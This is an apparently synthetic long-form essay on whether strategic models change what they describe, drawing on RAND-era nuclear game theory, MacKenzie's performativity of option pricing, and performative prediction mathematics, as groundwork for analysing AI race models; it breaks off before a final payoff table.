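# Do strategic models make themselves true? Nuclear strategy, AI races and the performativity of theory

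## Strategic models and the people who used them

A strategic model is a simplified account, in mathematics or in words, of how rivals choose when each one's best move depends on the other's. During the Cold War, American analysts built such models of the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Researchers now build similar models of companies and states competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). People have long disputed whether the nuclear analysts changed the contest they set out to describe. The same dispute about AI researchers is more recent.

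A model is performative when its use changes the thing it describes. A general who studies a model of surprise attack, for example, may put bombers on alert because of it. Once the generals on the other side notice the bombers, the situation the model describes has changed. A model of the tides is not performative, because using it does not change the tides. Did the strategic models of the 1950s and 1960s shape the nuclear forces, plans and treaties they described? And could published models of an AI race make governments and developers more competitive than they would otherwise be?

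### RAND and its strategists

After the Second World War the US Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, wanted to keep the scientists who had helped to win it. *RAND Corporation*, a history page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says the work began in December 1945 as Project RAND, under contract to the Douglas Aircraft Company, and that RAND became a separate corporation on 14 May 1948. RAND's *Our History* credits its researchers with helping American bombers to survive a surprise attack, and with theories of deterrence that helped to forestall nuclear war. These are RAND's claims about itself, and the second in particular is very hard to check. J. D. Williams, a mathematician and early RAND leader, made a more modest claim in 1962, that RAND had created a background that would help the country to leap when it was ready to. Influence of that sort may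 be real, but it is very difficult to trace to a particular model.

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, worked at RAND from 1951 to 1966 (INFORMS, *Bernard Brodie at RAND*) and wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, made his name with a study of where to base bombers, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954). Herman Kahn, a physicist, wrote about how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. Thomas Schelling, now the most famous of them, was an economist at Yale who came to RAND late. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) recounts that two of Schelling's articles on bargaining caught RAND's attention, and that he was a visiting consultant there in the summer of 1957. He published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960.

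These people used different methods. Some of the work at RAND was game theory, some was systems analysis, and much of the most famous writing was prose argument about threats and fear.

### Game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The analyst lists the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern launched the field with a book in 1944, and RAND researched game theory extensively.

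In *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) explained to a military audience why game theory had looked so promising. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the theory supplies a minimax strategy, the one whose worst result is the least bad. A commander who played it against an equally perceptive enemy could announce it beforehand and lose nothing on average, and would do better if the enemy blundered.

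The enthusiasm did not last. Games with interesting military content turned out to be too hard to solve, even with the best computers. General nuclear war is also not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously, and soldiers found the theory's answers for such games much less satisfying than its answers for zero-sum ones. Dalkey wrote that work on military applications died down to "a trickle", though he was arguing for a revival and so had some reason to overstate the neglect.

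The prisoner's dilemma is the game outsiders most often associate with nuclear strategy. It is named after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and are each tempted to confess. In the version below, racing replaces confessing. Each box gives A's payoff first, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
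| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and since B's payoffs are the same, B should race too. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Both racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of moves where neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

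The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's example of a group of hunters. They can bring down a stag if they all hold their posts, but any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the rewards for mutual restraint and for racing against a restrained rival have swapped places. A now does best by matching whatever B does. This gives two equilibria, a good one in which both show restraint and a bad one in which both race, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

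Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. If the numbers are real amounts, restraint in the stag hunt is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is worth exactly 1 more at every value of *p*.

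This matters a lot for whether a published model can do harm. A gloomy article about B's intentions changes nothing for an A who is already in a prisoner's dilemma, since A was going to race anyway. In a stag hunt the same article can push *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 and flip A's move. (There is also a nastier possibility, in which the players are in a stag hunt and an article convinces them that it is a prisoner's dilemma.)

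### Systems analysis

Systems analysis was RAND's method for helping the Air Force choose among expensive alternatives for bombers, bases and refuelling. It used calculation throughout, but Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture for a course on the subject, insisted that it was not the same as building models or games. He said that asking a useful question, inventing better alternatives and interpreting the results were much more critical than working the model. He found game theory helpful conceptually but "still far from direct application to any complex problem of policy". That fits Dalkey's account, and Wohlstetter was not campaigning for a revival of game theory.

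Wohlstetter wanted the analysis to include the enemy. RAND analysts working with maps would try out a defence, look for the best way around it, then try another defence and look again. RAND also used this approach in its work on air bases, and Wohlstetter called it a form of minimax analysis. So systems analysts took from game theory the habit of assuming the enemy would do his worst, but they mostly didn't solve games.

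One example in the lecture, which uses numbers he made up, shows the method at its best. It compares bombers based overseas with bombers based in the United States that refuel in the air. If the United States attacks first, the overseas force does much better, destroying three quarters of the Soviet strategic force while the home-based force destroys one quarter. If the Soviet Union attacks first, it destroys three quarters of the overseas force on the ground, and the remaining bombers manage only a very minor retaliation. The home-based force does not do much worse than when the United States attacks first.

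A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation by the side that was attacked. The overseas force in the example is excellent for a first strike but nearly useless for a second. Wohlstetter concluded that such a force provokes an attack rather than deterring one.

Yet he also admitted that deterrence in general did "not enter directly in our models". Although it was the most important idea in the subject, it appeared mainly in the prose around the calculations. Analysts briefly acknowledged it in the preface and then measured how well the bombers would do in the war.

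### Deterrence, stability and counterforce

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (RAND, 1958), Wohlstetter complained that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. He argued that it depends on the forces that survive an enemy attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), he called securing this capability the most critical task of the coming decade and said it was neither automatic nor easy.

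The two games help show why. If a surprise attack could disarm the rival, the best result for each side is to strike while the other waits, and the worst is to wait while the other strikes, so the standoff is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, striking a rival who waits ruins the striker too. Restraint then becomes the best reply to restraint, and the standoff looks much more like a stag hunt. Protecting the bombers changes the payoffs in this way, so anyone who persuades both governments to do it changes which game they are in.

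Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. A set of university course notes, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, turns this into arithmetic. Let D₁ be the damage that the United States could do to Soviet cities by striking first, and D₂ the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet strike. Let d₁ and d₂ be the same quantities for the Soviet Union. Then

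instability = (D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂).

Each bracket is one side's penalty for waiting. If both sides could do 100 units of damage by striking first and only 20 by striking second, instability is 80 × 80, or 6,400. If both protect their forces so well that they could still do 95 by striking second, it falls to 25. The formula gives zero whenever one side has no penalty for waiting, however large the other side's penalty is, so it measures only mutual fear and misses cases where just one side is tempted to attack.

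Historians disagree over whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling first had the idea of strategic stability, as Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Wilson credits Schelling, in a 1958 RAND paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and argues that he did not get the idea from game theory. Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a Keynesian macroeconomist, modelling how national income settles down after a shock, and he treated deterrence as the same type of system. For example, if each side answers a one-point rise in the other's alarm with a half-point rise in its own, a false alarm fades (1, ½, ¼ and so on). If each answers with a two-point rise, the alarm keeps growing. On Wilson's account, Wohlstetter and others then applied the new term to basing and targeting proposals they had worked out years before.

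Counterforce means targeting an opponent's weapons, while countervalue means targeting its cities. Schelling saw a problem with counterforce, although it sounds more humane. In a 1960 essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he pointed out that weapons that can hurt civilians but can't reach the enemy's strategic forces can be more stabilizing, because they tempt neither side to strike first.

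Dalkey's paper models the same choice in a game set after deterrence has failed. Each side can aim mainly at weapons or mainly at cities, and attacking weapons cannot prevent catastrophic retaliation. Aiming at cities then never does worse and sometimes does better, so both sides do it and both perish. Dalkey did not trust this result. When he added one assumption, that each side grows steadily less willing to trade damage as its own losses approach a catastrophic level, he found an equilibrium in which neither side suffers catastrophic damage. The outcome of such a game therefore depends on the payoffs the analyst chooses, and Dalkey warned that his own were probably a vast oversimplification too.

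### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

People who argue about the influence of strategic models are often arguing about different claims. *The Science of Strategy*, a survey chapter, presents systems analysis and game theory together as RAND's signature methods. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), an article on RAND's war games, makes the stronger claim that the quantitative approach, including game theory, became the dominant discourse of the Cold War over the objections of RAND's social scientists.

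Schelling spent decades denying that game theory had shaped his work. After winning a Nobel prize in 2005 for game-theoretic analysis, he said he was somewhat perplexed, because he had published the two works the committee stressed most before he knew any game theory. Wilson also cites two sceptical game theorists: Martin Shubik, who found little evidence that Schelling had used the formal theory, and Barry O'Neill, who calls its influence on nuclear strategy a myth. Schelling's denials should be partly discounted, though. Field (2014) points out in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that the preface to *The Strategy of Conflict* placed the book strictly within the theory of games, and that Schelling filled the book with payoff tables.

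Field has a better argument for the sceptics. On his reading, von Neumann saw the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma and drew the obvious conclusion that the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered a preventive or preemptive strike, but neither would approve an unprovoked one. So if von Neumann's advice did follow from game theory, the government rejected what the theory implied.

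So the sceptics look right about theorems. They have shown much less about vocabulary and habits of mind, such as thinking in moves and payoffs or assuming an enemy who always finds the best reply. Those can spread without anyone solving a game. And even if one school of thought had won completely at RAND, that would not establish what the Air Force and the White House did. Gavin, in *Beyond Deterrence*, warns that the history of nuclear thought is not the same as the history of nuclear policy, and that scholars have often used theories about what states should do to explain what they did.

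### AI race models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is one that far surpasses the best people at nearly all of it. An AI race model is a formal model in which rival companies or states trade off safety or restraint against speed as they develop such systems.

Anyone who models an AI race has to assign payoffs, as Dalkey did, but with less evidence. Dalkey could at least start from the kill probability of a missile. The payoffs for reaching superintelligence first or second depend on machines that do not exist yet and on what the rivals believe about each other, and some of those rivals will read the paper.

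## What it means for a model to be performative

The word "performative" comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* begins with a 1956 BBC radio talk in which Austin argued that some sentences do things instead of reporting them. A bride who says "I do" at her wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Her words work only if both partners are free to marry and an authorised person conducts the ceremony by the rules. If those conditions are met, nothing further has to happen for the words to take effect.

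In 1948, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described something different, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief causes the behaviour that makes it true. The classic case is a bank run. Even a sound bank keeps only part of its depositors' money as cash, so a rumour that it is about to fail can make it fail. This happens only if enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash before anyone lends it more.

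Michel Callon, a French sociologist, applied Austin's word to markets. In *The Laws of the Markets* (1998) he claimed that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy". By economics he meant all work, academic or not, to understand, analyse or equip markets. That definition is so wide that the claim is hard to deny and not very informative. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of what people do, unlike Halley's Comet, which would carry on without them. So people "perform" every market in a trivial sense, and the bar for calling a theory performative may be too low.

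### MacKenzie's degrees of performativity

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, made the claim narrow enough to test. The economist Milton Friedman had called economic theory an engine for analysing the world, as opposed to a photograph of it. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, argues that financial theory was an engine in another sense, because it altered the markets it analysed. He separates these possibilities:

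| Form | Condition it must meet |
|---|---|
| **Generic performativity** | People outside academic economics, such as traders or regulators, use the model. |
| **Effective performativity** | Their use of it makes a difference to what happens. |
| **Barnesian performativity** | Their use of it makes the world fit the model better. |
| **Counterperformativity** | Their use of it makes the world fit the model worse. |

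Every effective case is also a generic one, and the last two rows are opposite kinds of effective performativity. Barnesian performativity is named after Barry Barnes, a sociologist who wrote about beliefs that confirm themselves. For example, a piece of paper is money as long as people treat it as money.

The evidence gets harder to find further down the table. A historian can often establish generic performativity from what people read, wrote and built into their procedures. Effective performativity requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe directly. Barnesian performativity also requires measuring the model's fit before and after people adopted it. As MacKenzie admits, even a clear improvement in fit may have another cause.

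MacKenzie's best reason for speaking of performativity rather than self-fulfilling prophecies is that a model can affect what people do without anyone believing it. Once a bank has built a formula into its software, a trader who distrusts the formula, or has never heard of it, still trades on its results. He also wanted to avoid implying that the theory must have been false to begin with.

### Option pricing in Chicago

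The standard example of a performative model is a formula for pricing options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date. People had traded options for centuries without a good way to work out what they were worth.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost either $120 or $80 in a month, and ignore interest. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $20 or nothing. You can copy the option by buying half a share for $50, using $40 of borrowed money and $10 of your own. If the share rises, your half is worth $60, and you have $20 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, your half is worth $40, and you have nothing left. That is what the option pays, so the option should also cost $10. If other people are paying $13.50 for it, you can sell them one, spend $10 on the copy, and keep $3.50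 whatever happens to the share.

The calculation used the size of the possible move, but not the probability that the share would rise. If the share could go to $130 or $70, the copy would need a loan of $35 and would cost $15.

The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) worked out the same argument for a share whose price moves all the time, so that the trader has to keep adjusting the copy. Their formula, which Black and Scholes published in 1973, gives the price of a call option as

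C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left and r the interest rate on a riskless loan. N(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below x. The last input, σ, is the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates. The first term is the value of the shares in the copy and the second is the loan, which were $50 and $40 in the example above.

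Traders can look up every input except volatility (σ). They can also run the formula backwards, solving for σ from an option's market price to get the option's implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Economists used this prediction to test the model.

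The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had paid Scholes and Merton for theoretical prices, and he found that call options were trading 30 to 40 per cent above them. MacKenzie and Bamford quote him as telling Scholes, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, so Gladstein asked his firm for more capital to sell overpriced options. Such selling pushes market prices down towards the model's prices.

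Black was soon selling traders sheets of theoretical prices. Subscribers were instructed to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Trades like these narrow the gap between the two volatilities, and the economists' main test measured that gap.

The fit between prices and the formula did improve. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) recounts that Black and Scholes first tested the formula on New York's informal options market, using a broker's diaries, and found only an approximate match. Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, found that early prices in Chicago fitted even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the gap between Chicago prices and the formula had become economically insignificant. Mark Rubinstein's tests on trades from 1976 to 1978 found a good fit by the standards of social science.

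Some of the model's assumptions also became more realistic. Black and Scholes had assumed that anyone could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which the Federal Reserve's Regulation T prohibited. Options dealers later won an exemption if their shareholdings stayed close to the amount the model prescribed, so the model helped to bring about one of its own assumptions. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because markets moved towards its assumptions and traders used it to exploit mispricing, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed.

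Option prices would probably have fallen even without the model. Before 1973 brokers sold options as one-off contracts that customers could hardly compare, and they generally charged too much. The new exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody can be certain how much of the fall was due to the model. The evening out of implied volatilities is better evidence that the model affected prices, because traders were calculating those volatilities from the model and trading on the differences.

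### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent, its worst day ever. Futures on the broader S&P 500 index (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) fell 29 per cent. Under the model's assumptions about share prices, a fall that large had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

The model may have contributed to the crash. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a service that used the same copying method to limit their losses by selling more as prices fell. This works for one investor, whose trades barely move the price, as the model assumes. When many investors do it together, their sales push prices down and the lower prices trigger more sales. If that made the crash worse, it was counterperformativity, though it has proved impossible to say how much of the fall the insurers caused.

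After the crash, implied volatilities on the same share began to vary with the strike price, and they still do. This supports MacKenzie against the view that Chicago had simply learned the correct way to price options, because traders would be unlikely to abandon a correct method for good. But it isn't conclusive, because traders may have learned in 1987 that the formula had always underpriced the risk of a crash.

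Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, goes further and argues that the model never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. But traders who share a formula can bring option prices into line with it, and for about a decade they seem to have done so, even though they cannot stop shares from crashing by agreeing on what options are worth. The case for Barnesian performativity is therefore fairly good for Chicago option prices before the crash, but weak for the whole financial world that the model assumed.

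MacKenzie and Bamford describe two other ways that using a model can make it less accurate. One is gaming. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let banks download the models that the agencies used to rate bundles of debt. Banks could then search for the riskiest bundle that would still get a high rating. Default rates on some mortgage securities turned out to be about a hundred times higher than one agency had assumed in 2006.

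The other way is deliberate. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, adopted a model in which extreme price movements are common, and did so to make them less common. Nuclear strategists often had similar hopes. Wohlstetter described a surprise attack on vulnerable bombers because he wanted the Air Force to protect them. If the Air Force did so and no attack came, his description would look wrong. A model can therefore fit the world badly and still have influenced it.

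### Cases that look performative

A model can fit the world well because it was accurate all along, as a tide table is. To rule this out, a researcher needs a measurement of the model's fit from before people used it, or from somewhere they didn't use it. Galai's early Chicago prices make such a measurement possible.

Persuasion isn't enough either. If a minister reads a paper on arms races, finds it convincing and then signs the budget she would have signed anyway, the paper has changed her mind but not her decision. New vocabulary is a harder case. Managers at O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm, would tell the morning meeting that the firm needed to buy more "volatility", a way of talking that came from the model. It let traders compare dozens of options on a single scale, so it probably affected what they bought, but showing that would take more evidence than their use of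 the word.

People also use models to justify what they have already decided. MacKenzie cites the economists Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, whose study of the US government's auctions of radio spectrum in effect treats game theory as a justification for a process that would have turned out much the same without it. But a model that played no part in a decision may still help to keep that decision in force. The founders of the Chicago exchange made their case to regulators with a 1969 report that did not draw on the work of Black and Scholes, so the formula can't explain why they wanted an exchange. Yet the exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, credited the formula with ending the complaint that options were gambling, and thought it had enabled the exchange to thrive, though this is an insider's recollection.

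Finally, someone with enough power can rebuild an institution to match a theory, as economists trained in the Chicago tradition tried to do in Chile, especially under General Pinochet. If such an effort succeeds, the economy resembles the theory because it was rebuilt to do so. MacKenzie's definitions would count this as Barnesian, but it is very different from a prediction that comes true because people respond to it. The important evidence here concerns who held power and what they ordered.

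The rebuilding does not always work, either. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examines the spectrum auctions, which economists helped design, and concludes that they did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way.

### Objections to the concept

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that MacKenzie uses Austin's term without Austin's meaning. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, rather than a cause of it. A published formula has its influence through ordinary cause and effect, because people have to learn it, argue about it, program it and trade on it. Mäki adds that, by MacKenzie's definitions, physics "performs" bridges, since engineers use it and it makes a difference.

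MacKenzie and Bamford accept the main point. They say they are studying causes, so their conclusions are historical and somewhat tentative. Mäki seems right about the word "performative", and his bridge example is a good objection to applying it to every effective use of a theory, but not to Barnesian performativity. Steel followed the laws of mechanics just as closely before engineers learned them. Option prices, however, do seem to have fit the formula better once traders were using it, whether or not we call that performativity.

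The philosopher Francesco Guala, whom Mäki quotes, tried to keep a link with Austin. He argued that economics works partly as a norm for how rational agents behave, much as a priest who pronounces a couple married gives them obligations. Mäki replies that describing a rational agent may encourage people to imitate one but doesn't turn them into one. His reply also implies a limit on the influence of strategic models, since a theory of what a rational government would do can guide only governments that accept its authority, and they can still ignore it.

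The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss raise a more serious challenge. They argue that false theories cannot sustain themselves against reality. MacKenzie largely agrees. He says that if Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled their price, the error could not have lasted. In the example above, everyone would be paying $20 for an option that costs $10 to copy. Sellers could make $10 on each one without risk, and would keep selling until the price fell.

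That protection depends on someone being able to profit from the mistake. In the stag hunt, each side's best move is to match the other. If A falsely believes that B will race, A will race too. B sees this and does best to race as well, which makes A's belief true. Nothing corrects the error, because the belief has led both sides to the bad equilibrium, a kind of fixed point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a false belief that both sides will show restraint does not make itself true, because each side gains by racing whatever it expects the other to do. So whether Felin and Foss are right about a particular false theory depends on the game.

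### From thousands of prices to two governments

MacKenzie studied nuclear weapons before he turned to finance, and wrote a history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). But several parts of his method for studying options have to change before it can be applied to the Cold War.

In Chicago, Rubinstein could calculate how closely the model fit the world from thousands of trades. Models of deterrence rarely predict a number, so a historian has to decide in advance what would count as a better fit, such as more bombers on alert, different targets in a war plan or a particular clause in a treaty. Otherwise, almost anything a government did could count as confirmation.

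Economists could also compare New York with Chicago, or 1977 with 1988, but historians have no Cold War without RAND to compare with the real one. They must instead examine particular decisions, asking who had seen the model and when, and whether the decision contains anything that could only have come from it.

Errors also last longer in strategy than in finance, where a trader with a bad formula loses money within days. A government may never discover that its model of a rival is wrong, because we would expect peace both if deterrence worked and if the rival never meant to attack. If the model exaggerates the threat, the government builds a lot of unnecessary weapons, which can easily look prudent.

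Individuals matter much more in nuclear strategy than in a market. One sceptical trader among thousands makes little difference, but a president can refuse to act on a theory, as Truman and Eisenhower did when they rejected preventive war. A model may also need to convince only a handful of officials, since rivals can respond to the military forces those officials build without reading the model. A claim that a secret study in Washington changed the whole standoff therefore needs evidence both that the study changed American forces and that those forces affected what Moscow did next.

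## The mathematics of forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is about the simplest model anyone can publish, often just one number that either comes true or doesn't. But if people react to the forecast, their reactions may change whether it comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928, years before his book with von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern declared economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it was about.

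### Forecasts that survive publication

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that Morgenstern had overstated his case. Suppose a forecaster publishes the number q, and the outcome after people have reacted is R(q), where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The forecast is right if R(q) = q, and mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of R.

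At least one fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To see why, look at the gap R(q) − q. When q is 0 the gap can't be negative, because the outcome can't be below 0. When q is 1 the gap can't be positive. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero has to equal zero somewhere on the way. (This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.)

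Say a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner, so that

R(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

Every extra 10 points in the forecast bring the candidate 5 extra points of the vote. A forecast q is correct when q = 0.2 + 0.5q, which gives q = 0.4, or 40 per cent. A pollster who publishes 90 per cent will see a result of 65. If she publishes each result as her forecast for the next election, and voters react in the same way, the next two results are 52.5 and 46.25. Her error halves each time, and her forecasts approach 40.

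Now suppose that voters prefer the underdog, so that

R(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q.

A high forecast now loses the candidate votes, but 60 per cent is still a correct forecast, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If the pollster starts at 90 per cent and uses each result as the next forecast, the results are 45, 67.5 and 56.25 per cent, alternately below and above 60, and the error halves each time. Correct forecasting is therefore still possible when readers react against the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that drivers react this way to traffic forecasts, filling a road that they expect to be empty. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, scholars still dispute whether the bandwagon or the underdog effect is the norm in elections, so we often don't know whether R slopes up or down.

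Some bandwagons are much steeper. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share q of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings. Hardly anyone panics at a forecast of a few withdrawals, so R starts out almost flat. It climbs steeply in the middle, where each extra percentage point in the forecast frightens many people, and flattens again at the top, where nearly everyone is already withdrawing. The curve R(q) = 3q² − 2q³ has this S shape. It meets the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at q = 0, 0.5 and 1.

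The newspaper could publish any of these three numbers and be right, but 0.5 is unstable. If it publishes 0.6, about 65 per cent withdraw. If it then publishes 0.65, about 72 per cent do, and the forecasts rise towards 1. Starting from 0.4, they fall towards 0. Repeated forecasts return to a fixed point after a small error if the slope of R there is between −1 and 1, but at 0.5 the slope is 1.5.

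An S-shaped R is the worrying case for strategic models. A newspaper that correctly forecasts a run has an excellent record, but a forecast of no run would have been just as accurate.

### Where the proof runs out

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private forecast, one that nobody who could affect the outcome hears about, and concluded that making this forecast is the main difficulty of social prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that the forecaster must also know R, including how far people will believe her. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction can also fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster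 bases it on a very narrow class of data.

R can also jump, particularly when someone acts only above a threshold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. This would happen if an enemy were certain to attack unless the government took precautions, and the government took them only if its analysts put the chance of attack at 50 per cent or more. No forecast the analysts gave would then be right. If they used each outcome as their next forecast, their forecasts would alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

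Richard Rochberg, a Harvard graduate student who consulted for RAND, wrote about forecasts that change what they forecast in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967). He gave the example of famine warnings, which may spur the advances in farming that prevent the famine. He noted that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for a much weaker claim, such as that B will become more probable. He also saw a limit to using forecasts to influence events, because people pay relatively little attention to predictions obviously made for that purpose, and a forecaster who keeps being wrong loses credibility.

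Rochberg also tried to model readers who react to other readers. Suppose the President predicts a stock market crash, and a fraction *x* of investors believe him and sell. The same fraction of those investors also expect the selling itself to push prices down, a fraction *x* of that group take the reasoning one step further, and so on. If every step counts equally, the total selling is

x + x² + x³ + … = x / (1 − x).

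The later steps multiply the initial reaction by 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 if *x* is 0.2 but 5 if *x* is 0.8. The model is crude, as Rochberg knew, partly because it lets people sell the same shares twice. But it suggests that a report can have a larger effect when its readers know their rivals are reading it too.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in machine learning. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank later refits the model to data that its own decisions helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction and developed a general theory of it.

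Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people act on it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. E is an average over cases, and "arg min" means the setting that makes the average smallest. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it produces:

θ_S = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

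A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest loss when we judge every model on the data which that model would itself produce:

θ_O = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that in general neither property implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that heads comes up with probability 0.7 + 0.2(f − 0.5), where f is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1875, but a forecast of about 0.83 has a slightly lower error of 0.1833. That forecast overstates the probability of heads, which is then about 0.77, but it also makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

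When does refitting settle down? Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires the slope of R to stay between −1 and 1. The slope had size 0.5 in both elections above, so the error halved each time. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, refitting may never converge.

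Convergence to a stable model is only weak evidence that the model is good, though. Stable and optimal models lie close together if people react only weakly to the model, and the 2020 paper gives a bound on the distance. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal when the reaction is strong.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an event happens with probability q + 0.01 if the forecast q is at most one half, and q − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find such randomised solutions efficiently, however much R jumps. But the event then happens about half the time, and the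 squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 cuts the error to 0.01 and makes the event happen 1 per cent of the time. Always forecasting 1 gives the same error but makes the event happen 99 per cent of the time.

If the event is a war, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but the forecast of 1 comes true in a catastrophe. Even a performatively optimal forecast is optimal only for what the loss measures. Perdomo notes that a forecaster could choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. The forecaster is then trying to bring that outcome about, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as distinct from learning.

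Stable models have been compared to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give anyone a reason to reject it. Likewise, a government whose false belief has started a race gets no reason from the race to reject that belief.

### A report that starts a race

A surprisingly small change in belief can lead two governments into a race. In the version of the stag hunt below, a government that shows restraint alone does especially badly. Government A's payoff is listed first.

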